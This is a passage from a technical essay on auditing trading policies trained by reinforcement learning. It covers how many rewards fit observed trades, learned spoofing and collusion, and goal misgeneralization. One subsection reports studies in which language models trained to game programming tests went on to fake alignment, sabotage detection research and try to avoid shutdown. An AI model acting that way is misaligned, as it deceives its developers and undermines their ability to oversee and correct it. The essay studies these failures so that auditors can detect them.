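The formula adds an amount at the end of each step and subtracts it at the start of the next, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. The trader's choices can't affect that state, so every strategy's return changes by the same amount and the best strategy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for any potential in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Developers use shaping to speed up training, so a firm's own reward code may contain such terms, and an auditor could misread those too.

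In the market where the auditor recorded the trades, a policy trained on the mistaken reward would earn as much of the true reward as the original trader does. Roa-Vicens and colleagues scored recovered rewards by earnings in the same market, so this one would have received a perfect score on their test.

### When sales often fail

Suppose now that only one in four offers to sell finds a buyer, and the trader receives the €3 only when an offer is accepted. An offer then pays €0.75 on average. To predict how the trader would adapt, the auditor keeps the recovered payment for each state and action, including −2 for every offer to sell.

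| Action | Return, true reward | Return, recovered reward with fixed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Buy when flat | 2.86 | −1.00 |
| Wait when flat | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| Offer to sell when long | 4.29 | −5.38 |
| Wait when long | 3.86 | −5.00 |

Under the true reward, the trader continues to buy and sell, but the auditor predicts that it will stop trading and keep any share it already holds.

The error is charging €2 for every offer. That charge is right only when the offer leads to a sale, because the trader then receives €3 but gives up a potential of 5 by leaving the long state. If the offer fails, the trader stays long, and the payment should be $0 + 4.5 - 5 = -0.5$. The average payment for an offer is therefore $0.25 \times (-2) + 0.75 \times (-0.5) = -0.875$. Using this average, the auditor would predict correctly.

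But the auditor could not have learned from the record what an unfilled offer pays, because every offer in the original market was filled. If an unfilled offer cost the trader more than about €0.52, the trader would indeed stop buying, and its past trades would look the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if the payment can depend on what happens after an action, a reward that fits the old record can have any average payment wherever the new market responds differently from the old one.

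Skalse and colleagues argue that whether ambiguity matters depends on how the record will be used. A record is good enough for a particular use if any two rewards that would produce the same record would also give the same answer in that use. By this standard, records of an optimal trader are enough to work out an optimal policy in the same market, but not to predict what the trader would do if fill rates changed. A supervisor considering a new rule usually wants a prediction of this second kind, since the rule would change the market. Cao and colleagues make a similar point by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people's decision rules change when economic policy does.

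### How many rewards fit

A trader that sometimes errs can reveal more than a perfect one, because costly mistakes should be rarer than cheap ones. Cao and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model of such a trader, with a known weight $\lambda$ on its bonus for unpredictability. They then show that every reward that fits its policy $\pi$ has the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

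where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The auditor can choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and each choice gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. With the 243 states and 22 actions that Yang and colleagues used for the E-mini, the reward consists of 5,346 payments. The action probabilities settle 5,103 of them, which leaves 243 free. A trader that never errs leaves even more freedom, since its record shows which action is best but not by how much.

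Recent work has confirmed and extended this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous quantities such as prices, and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards for actions the trader never takes.

An auditor who wants a single reward therefore has to add an assumption, such as that the reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such assumptions, including sparsity, meaning that most payments are zero. In the flat-or-long example, the true reward has two nonzero payments, but so does a reward that pays nothing for buying or selling and charges €0.89 for waiting when flat and €1.11 for waiting when long. This second reward fits equally well, with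 potentials of 8.95 and 11.05. An auditor who found it might report that the firm rewards turnover, as the bonus that Aldridge and colleagues gave their "manipulator" did, when the trader pursues profit.

Another option is to normalise the reward by fixing some payments in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains how this picks one reward from all those that fit. Setting both payments for waiting to zero gives the right answer in the flat-or-long example. It would give the wrong answer if the firm charged €0.50 for each period that the trader waited with a share. The auditor would then find no charge for waiting, but buying would seem to cost €4.50 more and selling would seem to pay €5 more. A supervisor therefore could not use this normalisation to check whether a market maker's reward contains an inventory charge,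 because it assumes there is none.

The auditor could also assume that the reward depends only on the state, as in Yang and colleagues' linear program. For a trader that alternates perfectly, the only state-only reward that fits is a constant, because the trader would never sell if being long were rewarded more than being flat, and would never buy if it were rewarded less. If the trader makes occasional mistakes but usually buys when flat and usually sells when long, no state-only reward fits, so the auditor can at least tell that the assumption is wrong.

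### Evidence other than orders

Watching the trader learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the plain reward but starts with the potentials as its Q-values. In the example, suppose one Q-table starts at zero and trains on the recovered reward. Its first sale produces an error of $-2 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = -2$. If another table starts at 5 for both actions when long and trains on the true reward, its first sale produces the same error, $3 + 0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -2$. An auditor who saw only the trades from each saved version could not tell which reward the firm had used.

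The total score of each run may not distinguish the true reward function from the recovered one. If every run starts flat, where the potential is zero, both give the same discounted total for any sequence of trades. The finished Q-table does distinguish them, because the subtraction that could reveal the "manipulator's" bonus gives a reward for selling of $11.05 - 0.9 \times 8.95 \approx 3$ under the true function and $6.05 - 0.9 \times 8.95 \approx -2$ under the recovered one.

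### Changing the conditions

Shaping preserves the best policy only if it uses the trader's own discount factor. Suppose the firm retrains the trader with a discount factor of 0.25. Under the true reward, buying is no longer worthwhile, because $-1 + 0.25 \times 3 = -0.25$. The trader would sell any share it held and wait. Under the recovered reward, it would buy a share and hold it for ever. The auditor could therefore reject one of these rewards as soon as the retrained policy started to trade.

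Cao and colleagues prove that an auditor can identify the reward up to a constant if they know a trader's policies under two discount factors, or in two markets that respond differently enough to the trader's actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how different the markets must be. Identification fails if the auditor can apply one potential in the first market and another in the second, and get the same shaped reward in both.

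Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test in a random environment with ten states and five actions. They first used one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, and recovered rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but differed from the true reward. When they added a policy trained with a discount factor of 0.25, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant from each of six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large.

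This theorem is of limited use to an outside auditor. Anyone who can have the firm retrain its policy with a new discount factor can probably read the reward code as well. Different markets are easier to find, but the trader must be optimal in each of them. If a firm trains a network for one market and uses it in a second without retraining, its orders there come from a policy trained for other conditions, so they are not the best response that the theorem requires.

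The theorem also assumes that each action in each state has the same payment in both markets. An offer to sell breaks this assumption if its average payment falls from €3 to €0.75 when fewer offers fill. If an auditor applies the method anyway to a slightly noisy trader that has adapted to both fill rates, exactly one reward fits, apart from a constant. That reward pays €2 for buying and charges €0.33 for every period the trader starts long, whether it offers its share or waits.

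This reward misdescribes the objective because it omits any gain from selling. Yet it predicts the trader's behaviour correctly at every fill rate, because with a potential of 3.33 when long, a filled offer and an unfilled one both come to −€0.33. Its prediction would fail if the discount factor fell to 0.25, because the trader would then stop buying, whereas under this reward it would continue. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a related theorem that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee correct predictions in new ones even when the reward is not fully identified. An auditor who cares about fill rates should therefore look for records in which fill rates vary.

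### When other traders react

Other traders are part of the conditions too. Suppose a market maker has to choose its quote before it sees its rival's, and the rival quotes wide half the time and narrow the other half. One reward pays the market maker €4 for a wide quote when the rival also quotes wide, and nothing when the rival quotes narrow. Another pays €2 for a wide quote in either case. Both pay €1 for a narrow quote. Against this rival, a wide quote earns €2 on average under both rewards, so the market maker quotes wide under both and its orders are the same. If the rival began to quote narrow all the time, the market maker would switch to narrow quotes under the first reward but keep quoting wide under the second.

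Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this kind of ambiguity can prevent any method from guaranteeing a good choice of strategy. This happens in some games when the observer sees responses to only one fixed policy, even with unlimited observations. They aim for a reward that is good enough for choosing a strategy to which the other player will then respond, rather than the exact reward.

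If the observer chooses its own policy in each round to make the responses as informative as possible, then after $K$ rounds the loss from using the recovered reward is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features in the reward. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds, and provably no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases. An auditor could use the same idea to choose which price cuts to force in a simulated market. However, the bound assumes a repeated one-step game, known features and a particular pattern of mistakes, so it does not yet cover an order book with inventories.

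### Traders that may not be optimal

The results so far depend on knowing how the trader turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that converts the reward into a policy. They show that if the planner can be anything, every reward fits every policy. For example, a trader that wants to lose money but always picks the worst action for that purpose would trade exactly like one that wants to make money and always picks the best action.

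Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an auditor cannot rule out such explanations by favouring simpler ones, because the opposite reward with the opposite planner is about as simple as the sensible pair. Some absurd pairs are even simpler, such as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Observing the policy in more environments does not help either, because the inept loss-seeker would match the competent profit-seeker in all of them. The auditor therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the behaviour.

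Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, but an auditor of a learned policy can get some of the missing information from the training record. If the record shows that training made high-scoring actions more likely, the inept loss-seeker is no longer a plausible explanation. The auditor still wouldn't know from this how close to optimal the policy became.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can also lead the auditor to rule out the true reward. Say the auditor knows that a sale pays €3 and waiting pays nothing, but not what a purchase costs. A trader with discount factor $\gamma$ will alternate between buying and selling only if a purchase costs no more than $3\gamma$. If the auditor sees the trader alternate and assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when the true one is 0.9, the auditor will put the limit at €1.50 instead of €2.70, and will wrongly rule out a true cost of €2.

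In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which errors of this kind the standard methods can tolerate. They also cite earlier research which found that a wrong list of available actions can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, an auditor who did not know that a risk limit had blocked a market maker's purchases might conclude that the market maker dislikes inventory.

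### Reporting a set of rewards

Despite this ambiguity, an auditor may need only a fact that holds for every reward that fits the trades, rather than the true reward itself. Shaping can change the apparent reward for a purchase, but not the difference in total discounted reward between two sequences that start in the same state, end in the same state and take equally long. In the flat-or-long example, buying and then selling is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 1.7$ more than waiting twice. The difference is $3.5 - 0.9 \times 2 = 1.7$ under the recovered reward, and $0.89 + 0.9 \times 0.89$, or about 1.7, under the reward that penalises waiting. The auditor can safely report that the trader gains from a round trip, but not that buying is itself rewarded.

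A supervisor who suspects spoofing could try the same comparison without knowing how the reward scores a cancelled order. One sequence would be to post a large buy order, sell shares and then cancel the order, and the other would be to sell the same shares without posting the buy order. In a real order book, the difficulty would be finding two such sequences that end in the same state.

Skalse and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions and describing the ambiguity that remains, instead of adding assumptions until only one reward is left. They take this approach from econometrics, particularly from Charles Manski. For the flat-or-long trader, an auditor could assume that the trader is optimal, its discount factor is 0.9, a completed sale pays €3, and waiting and unfilled offers pay nothing. The only unknown is then the cost of a purchase, and the report could look like this:

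| Question | Answer across all fitting rewards |
|---|---|
| What does a purchase cost the trader? | At most €2.70 |
| Would it keep trading if a sale paid €4? | Yes |
| If one offer in four filled, would it still try to sell a share it held? | Yes |
| If one offer in four filled, would it still buy? | Not determined: yes if a purchase costs less than €2.08, no if it costs more |

The true cost is €1, but the auditor can't identify it from the record because every cost up to €2.70 fits equally well. The auditor could assign probabilities to these costs, but those probabilities would only reflect what the auditor believed beforehand.

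The last row also suggests which experiment to run. Suppose the firm lets the trader adapt to a simulated market where one offer in four fills, and the trader still buys. A purchase then costs at most €2.08. If the trader stops buying when only one offer in twenty fills, a purchase costs at least €0.93. These two results would narrow the range from "at most €2.70" to between €0.93 and €2.08, which may be precise enough for the supervisor's purpose.

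Real traders are not perfect, so the report should also say how much error it allows. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show how to do this. For each trader, the auditor declares the largest shortfall $\epsilon$ from the best possible return, and keeps every reward $r$ under which

$$\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi) \le \epsilon.$$

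Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the discounted average payment per period from policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. If the auditor allows a shortfall of €0.10 a period and the trader starts with no position, the largest possible cost of a purchase rises from €2.70 to €2.89.

When several traders share a reward, such as policies the firm trained with different random seeds, the auditor keeps only the rewards that pass for all of them. Adding a trader can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can become accurate even if none of the traders is close to optimal, as long as their behaviour is varied enough. They measure the remaining ambiguity as the most that the truly optimal policy could fall short under any reward still in the set. If this shortfall is zero, that policy is optimal in the market studied under every remaining reward.

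The method was tested on a grid world and on language models, not on traders. Its set of rewards also includes the constant reward unless the auditor adds something to exclude it, as the fixed €3 payment for a sale does here. If the auditor sets the declared shortfall too low, the set may exclude the true reward, and adding more traders will not restore it.

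## Whether a policy pursues the reward it was trained on

An auditor who has the reward code does not have to work out which of the many rewards that fit the trades was used in training, but the trained policy may still pursue something else. Suppose a market-making policy trained on profit minus inventory risk starts to do something its developers never expected. It may have found a way to earn the reward that nobody had thought of. Training may have gone wrong, so that the policy misses a better way to earn the reward. Or the policy may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training. The firm needs to know which, because it would have to change the reward in the first case, the learning procedure in the second and the training data in the third.

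### Manipulation that the reward does not mention

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, asked when spoofing would be the best choice for a trader who wants to grow a portfolio. They model the market as a small grid in which each square is a level of growth, and the trader moves between squares by buying or selling one of two contracts. An obstacle on one square represents a lack of counterparties. The trader can place honest orders, place spoofing versions of the same orders, or do nothing. A spoofing order shifts the obstacle to another square. Each move subtracts 1 from the trader's reward, and reaching the target adds 1.

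Spoofing was among the best actions in most states, and from one state it reached the target in two steps instead of four. When the researchers raised the cost of every spoofing order to 4.53, as a fine would, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, since spoofing was among the best actions in some states even when it shifted the obstacle only one time in ten.

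This early study gives little evidence of what a policy would discover on its own. The researchers supplied spoofing as a ready-made action, decided that it would work, and chose a grid in which it could be optimal. They also calculated the best actions from full knowledge of the market, so no program had to find them by trial and error.

In 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, left out the ready-made action. Their market maker has much the same reward as the one in the running example, wealth less a penalty for inventory, and it can only place ordinary orders. It sees its inventory and the tilt of the order book,

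$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a},$$

where $V^b$ and $V^a$ are the volumes waiting at the best bid and the best ask. With 600 shares at the bid and 200 at the ask, $\omega$ is 0.5. The model treats the book as buy-heavy above 1/3, sell-heavy below −1/3 and neutral in between.

Other traders respond to the tilt. On Nasdaq in April 2023, orders for the immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. These orders were smaller when the book was buy-heavy, but together they still bought almost four times as many shares per second. A market maker with shares to sell therefore has a better chance of selling them when the book is buy-heavy, and it can make the book buy-heavy by placing a large buy order itself.

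Cartea and colleagues worked out the best strategy for this reward, so their result applies to any learning program that learns well enough to find it. They count a sequence as spoofing if the market maker places a large order and then, at the next step, an order on the opposite side. In every stock they considered, the best strategy included such sequences for some range of inventory penalties. When two market makers learned at the same time, they could also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

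The size of the inventory penalty therefore helps to predict spoofing, although the formula has no term for cancelled orders. Someone may trade with the large order and leave the market maker with shares it did not want, and a small penalty makes this risk more tolerable. If the firm in the running example halves $\lambda$ so that its market maker can hold larger positions, the change may also make spoofing the best strategy. The auditor could not find the value of $\lambda$ at which this happens by reading the code, because it depends on the spread and on how other traders respond to the tilt.

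The market maker sometimes even does better if its large order trades, because it can quickly close the new position while the book is still tilted. A surveillance team that looks only for large orders that, like Coscia's, almost never trade would miss this behaviour.

The Nasdaq figures show how traders respond to tilts that arose in ordinary trading, and the model assumes that they respond the same way to a tilt the market maker created. Cartea and colleagues report that their conditions still hold when a large order only sometimes tilts the book, provided its effect is meaningful. If other traders learned to recognise and ignore such orders, a policy would gain much less from placing them.

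### A trained program that moved the price

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, did train a program. Their market has one asset and no order book, and its price follows a fixed rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the number of shares the trader buys (negative when it sells), $\xi_t$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is volatility. The constants $\theta$ and $\delta$ determine how far an order moves the price. With $\delta$ at 0.1, an order for ten shares moves the price only 1.26 times as far as an order for one, so buying ten shares one at a time raises the price about eight times as much as selling ten at once lowers it. An additional trading cost, which grows with the square of the order, limits how much a trader can gain from this difference. The trader has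 to start and finish with no shares, so any expected profit must come from its own effect on the price.

The researchers used deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm in which one network chooses the order and another estimates the return. The policy's inputs were its inventory, the time and the price, and it was trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps. The researchers compared it with two optimisers, one given the exact price rule and the other given only the rule's form, with the constants to be estimated from simulated trades. The table gives the average cash from a round, in units of 0.0001.

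| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with the exact rule | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Optimiser with estimates from 5,000 executions | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimiser with estimates from 500 executions | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learned policy | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The learned policy made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower volatilities. At the middle volatility, it beat both optimisers that relied on estimates, even though one of them had ten times as much data. No method made a significant profit at the highest volatility. The researchers derived the highest volatility from Microsoft's share price and describe it as realistic, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a policy with this much data would find the same opportunity in a real share.

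Tsaknaki and colleagues built the opportunity for manipulation into their market, and they state that they do not claim learning creates manipulation where none is possible. Nobody else in the market notices the pattern or trades against it, and the price never drifts back after an order.

It is also uncertain whether the policy was pursuing profit. The paper gives the training reward as

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2,$$

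where $\kappa$ sets the additional trading cost. This formula pays the policy for buying, whereas a purchase reduces the trader's cash. The trained policy bought for 20 steps and sold at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, it sold first and bought back later.

Discounting could produce both patterns even if orders did not move the price. At a constant price of €100 and a discount factor of 0.99, buying a share immediately adds 100 to the return under this formula, and selling it 20 steps later subtracts only about 82. With the sign reversed, selling first has the same advantage. If the program used the formula as printed, its profitable effect on the price may have been a by-product of a reward for buying early. An auditor could check this by training the same program in a market where an order's impact is proportional to its size, because no round trip would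 be profitable there with these trading costs. If the policy still bought for 20 steps and then sold, it could not have learned to do so from the profits of manipulation.

### Collusion by threat and collusion by bad luck

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) train profit-seeking programs that can end up with nearly the same profits for quite different reasons. They simulate a market where at least two of these programs act as speculators who know what an asset will pay at the end of each period. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price falls below the asset's long-run average value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets a price.

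The reward is the profit on each trade. If the asset will pay €1.50 and costs €1.20, buying ten units earns €3. But larger orders push the price towards €1.50, so the speculators earn the most in total if they all limit their orders. Each speculator is a Q-learning program that receives the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price, but not the other speculators' orders.

When there is little noise and investors who ignore news have a strong presence, the previous price shows fairly reliably whether all the programs held back by placing small orders. Early in training, the programs often trade at random, and a program that places large orders against the others earns high profits. As exploration declines, all the programs place large orders and profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders earn more in periods that follow a moderate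 price move. They start to hold back in those periods, which keeps price moves moderate and so sustains the pattern. After a large price move they still trade aggressively, which punishes any program that failed to hold back.

Each program profits from holding back because of how the others would react. These policies are therefore pursuing their reward successfully, using a strategy that is not part of the reward.

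With a lot of noise, the price no longer reveals who held back, and threats of this kind stop working. The programs often hold back anyway, because of what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose that a small order always earns €4, while a large one earns €25 half the time and loses €15 the other half, for an average of €5. If we leave out later rewards, the Q-value update becomes

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

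Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the program has correctly estimated the small order at 4 and the large order at 5. It chooses the large order. If it loses €15, its new estimate for that order is $5 + 0.1 \times (-15 - 5) = 3$. The program now prefers the small order and never tries the large one again unless it happens to explore, so the mistaken estimate of 3 remains.

If the large order earns €25 instead, the estimate rises to 7, which is also wrong. But the program keeps placing large orders, and later results correct the estimate. One loss lowers it to 4.8 and another to about 2.8, and the program then stops placing large orders. Large orders gradually disappear even though they are the better choice, because once the program stops placing them, it no longer gets the results that could correct an estimate that is too low.

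With less noise, this is much less likely. If a large order earned either €7 or €3, the estimate would need at least seven poor results to fall below 4. A lower $\alpha$ also makes it less likely, because each result then changes the estimate less. In the simulated market, large orders are more exposed to this kind of luck, because a speculator that buys when noise traders happen to be buying pays a higher price, and the extra cost is greatest on a large order.

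In this example, each program gives up an average of €1 by avoiding large orders. But the others avoid them too, so prices move less and all the speculators earn more than they would under competition. This would also explain why Tran and Yu's Q-learners held back in a similar trading game but did not react when one of them stopped doing so.

### How to tell a threat from a learning error

An auditor who can retrain the policies can tell the two kinds of collusion apart in several ways. According to Dou and colleagues, more noise reduces collusion based on threats and increases collusion from over-pruning. Raising the discount factor makes threats more effective, since future punishment counts for more, but has little effect on over-pruning. In an earlier version of the paper, they also find that a higher $\alpha$ increases profits from over-pruning. They report there that programs using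 threats profit mainly at the expense of the investors who ignore news, while programs with the learning bias profit mainly from noise traders.

In his 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein shows profits well above competitive levels when noise is low or high, but not in between. A firm could therefore use the same reward and algorithm in three markets and get high profits from threats in one, high profits from learning errors in another and nearly competitive profits in the third. The simulations may not cover every level of noise equally well.

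More capable programs might avoid the learning error but find a more harmful way to profit. Goldstein describes newer experiments with programs that plan ahead instead of only reacting to past results. When good news arrives, these programs buy together and push the price above the asset's true value, then gradually sell as it falls back. They profit from momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising. Here too, the researchers put the exploited traders in the market, and the programs would not make the same profit without traders who follow prices.

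### Whether the simulations carry over to real markets

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, which he defines as a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues themselves say that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Brown's objection is strongest for over-pruning, where no program responds to the others' restraint. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terms, but they point out that it harms liquidity and makes prices less informative in much the same way.

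Other critics doubt that the programs in such studies are realistic. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the Q-learning algorithm in the pricing experiments works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that Q-learning programs competed more when they explored more thoroughly. A firm that spent more on training might therefore remove some of the apparent collusion without intending to.

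Goldstein thinks external validity, meaning whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, is less of a problem for programs than for people, because people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment and programs have no such awareness. This argument works well for a Q-table but is less convincing for a language model, since Tran and Yu changed the prices their agents charged by adding one line to the instructions. The argument also leaves open whether the simulated market resembles a real one.

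The study, which an earlier version of the paper describes as a proof of concept, makes an important simplification: all the speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings. The earlier version argues that this could also happen in practice, because if one firm adopted a better algorithm, its rivals would have to follow and all would earn less, so none would start. But the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. It would hold back only if it expected them to catch up quickly, and trading firms regularly pay for short-lived advantages. Over-pruning therefore seems most likely to persist where firms buy the same system from the same vendor.

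### Seeking what went along with the reward

A policy can also become skilled at its task while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave early demonstrations, including one in CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agents usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The training scores could not have revealed the problem, because reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin. Agents missed the coin much less often if the researchers had moved it in a small share of the training levels.

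In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training had more chests than keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that an agent may keep pursuing something other than its training reward even when it can observe the consequences. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses.

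The same could happen in trading. In a hypothetical case, a firm trains a policy on profit, using hourly data from a period when large investors were slowly building up positions. The policy's two inputs are the direction of these investors' orders and whether the price rose or fell over the past hour. The investors' orders move the price, so a position in their direction gains 0.05% an hour on average, while a position against them loses 0.05%. Trading costs 0.01%. In the training data, the past hour's price change is in the same direction as the investors' orders in 98% of hours.

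A policy that follows the investors earns 0.04% an hour. One that follows the trend earns almost as much:

$$0.98 \times 0.04\% - 0.02 \times 0.06\% \approx 0.038\%.$$

If hourly returns have a standard deviation of 0.5%, distinguishing these two averages with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 hours of trading, or roughly 12 years of stock-market hours. Training on profit would therefore do little to favour one policy over the other. Once the investors finish, the trend agrees with the remaining large orders only half the time. The policy that follows the large orders still earns 0.04% an hour, but the one that follows the trend loses 0.01%. The trend-following policy may still split its orders carefully and respect its position limits while it loses money.

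This policy might still be pursuing profit, but with a bad forecast. The hours when the trend and the investors' orders point in opposite directions help to test this. The orders are better evidence about profit, so a policy that used the trend as evidence about profit should stop following it in those hours. They made up 2% of the hours in the training data, so the policy had some opportunity to learn the difference. If it still follows the trend in those hours, "follows momentum" predicts its behaviour better than "pursues profit".

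The policy's orders might look just like those of Aldridge and colleagues' herd-follower, whose reward included a bonus for following the trend. The reward code shows whether the developers rewarded momentum. If they did, the firm should remove the bonus. If they didn't, it should add training data in which following momentum doesn't lead to profit, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

The direct demonstrations come from games, and none of the trading experiments described above tested for this problem. The closest market example is Tran and Yu's agent, which always charged its cost plus 0.50, a good price only at the scale it had trained on.

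### When exploiting the reward changes other behaviour

Training a language model on a narrow reward can also change what it does in unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for research into detecting such behaviour, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

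Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but problems remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools. Changing the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable was more effective. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not go on to misbehave more widely. The score and the exploits were the same with or without this change, so an auditor who had the reward code but not the instructions could not have predicted which model would go on to sabotage other work.

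Mia Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *School of Reward Hacks*, without using reinforcement learning. They trained models on more than a thousand examples of gaming the evaluation in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down in tests unrelated to those tasks.

Neither study involved trading, and both made the exploits unusually easy to learn. MacDiarmid and colleagues described them to the model beforehand, and Taylor and colleagues supplied examples. It would still be sensible for a firm to look for similar effects. If it trains a language model on profit in a simulator that wrongly fills every order at the midpoint, the model may learn to exploit this error. The firm might correct the simulator and assume the problem is solved, but an auditor should also check how the model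 behaves outside trading, such as whether it reports its losses accurately to the risk department.

A small network that outputs only price quotes has no general habits of conversation or honesty for training to change. It can still keep using an exploit it learned in training when it trades in a market where the exploit no longer works.

### Checks that separate the explanations

An auditor can best predict a policy's behaviour from its reward when they also know the market in which it trained. They can then calculate which strategies earn high reward, as Cartea and colleagues did, and expect a policy that learned well to find one of them. This prediction is less reliable if noisy results distorted the learning, and less reliable still in a new market where the reward no longer correlates with the same things as in training.

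Suppose the market maker in the running example posts large buy orders when it holds surplus shares. The auditor has the training market, can retrain the policy, and can run altered versions of it. Three checks should give different results depending on the cause.

| Check | Pursues the reward by an unexpected strategy | Learning error | Seeks something that accompanied the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
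| In the training market, replace the large orders with the best known alternative | Reward falls | Reward rises | Reward changes little |
| Retrain in the same market with more exploration and a lower learning rate | The orders usually return | The orders become rarer | The orders may return |
| Run the unchanged policy where its inputs show that the orders no longer earn the reward | The orders stop, if training included similar situations | No clear prediction | The orders continue |

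For the first check, the auditor has to hold the other learned policies fixed, because under over-pruning, a single speculator gains by trading more only while the others keep holding back. If the auditor replaces the large orders with an honest strategy but has overlooked a better one, the replacement will seem to lower the reward, and the auditor may mistake a learning error for a clever strategy. Retraining with several random seeds makes this mistake less likely, because some of the new policies may learn the better strategy.

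The last check is the easiest to misread, because a trained network does not adapt to changes that its inputs don't show. Even a policy that had learned to spoof for profit may keep posting large orders after they stop working. The auditor therefore has to choose situations that the policy can recognise, such as the hours when the momentum trader could see large investors buying while the price was falling. If training never included such situations, the policy could not have learned to treat them differently, and the check can show how it behaves in them but not whether it was seeking profit.

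## Whether the available records and access allow reconstruction

To rerun a trading decision, an auditor needs the policy exactly as it was at the time and the exact market data it received. Suppose that at 10:14:07 one day in March, the market maker in the running example posted an order to buy 4,000 shares. It sold 1,000 shares a third of a second later and then cancelled the buy order. In July, a supervisor asks the firm to explain this.

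The order came from a calculation of the form

$$a_t = f(\theta_t, o_t, h_t, u_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the network's weights at time $t$, and $o_t$ is everything it observed, including its inventory. Some policies also carry a memory $h_t$ from earlier steps. The last term, $u_t$, is the random number used to pick one action from the network's output probabilities. The firm's risk limits or staff may then block or cancel the order.

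### One order, traced backwards

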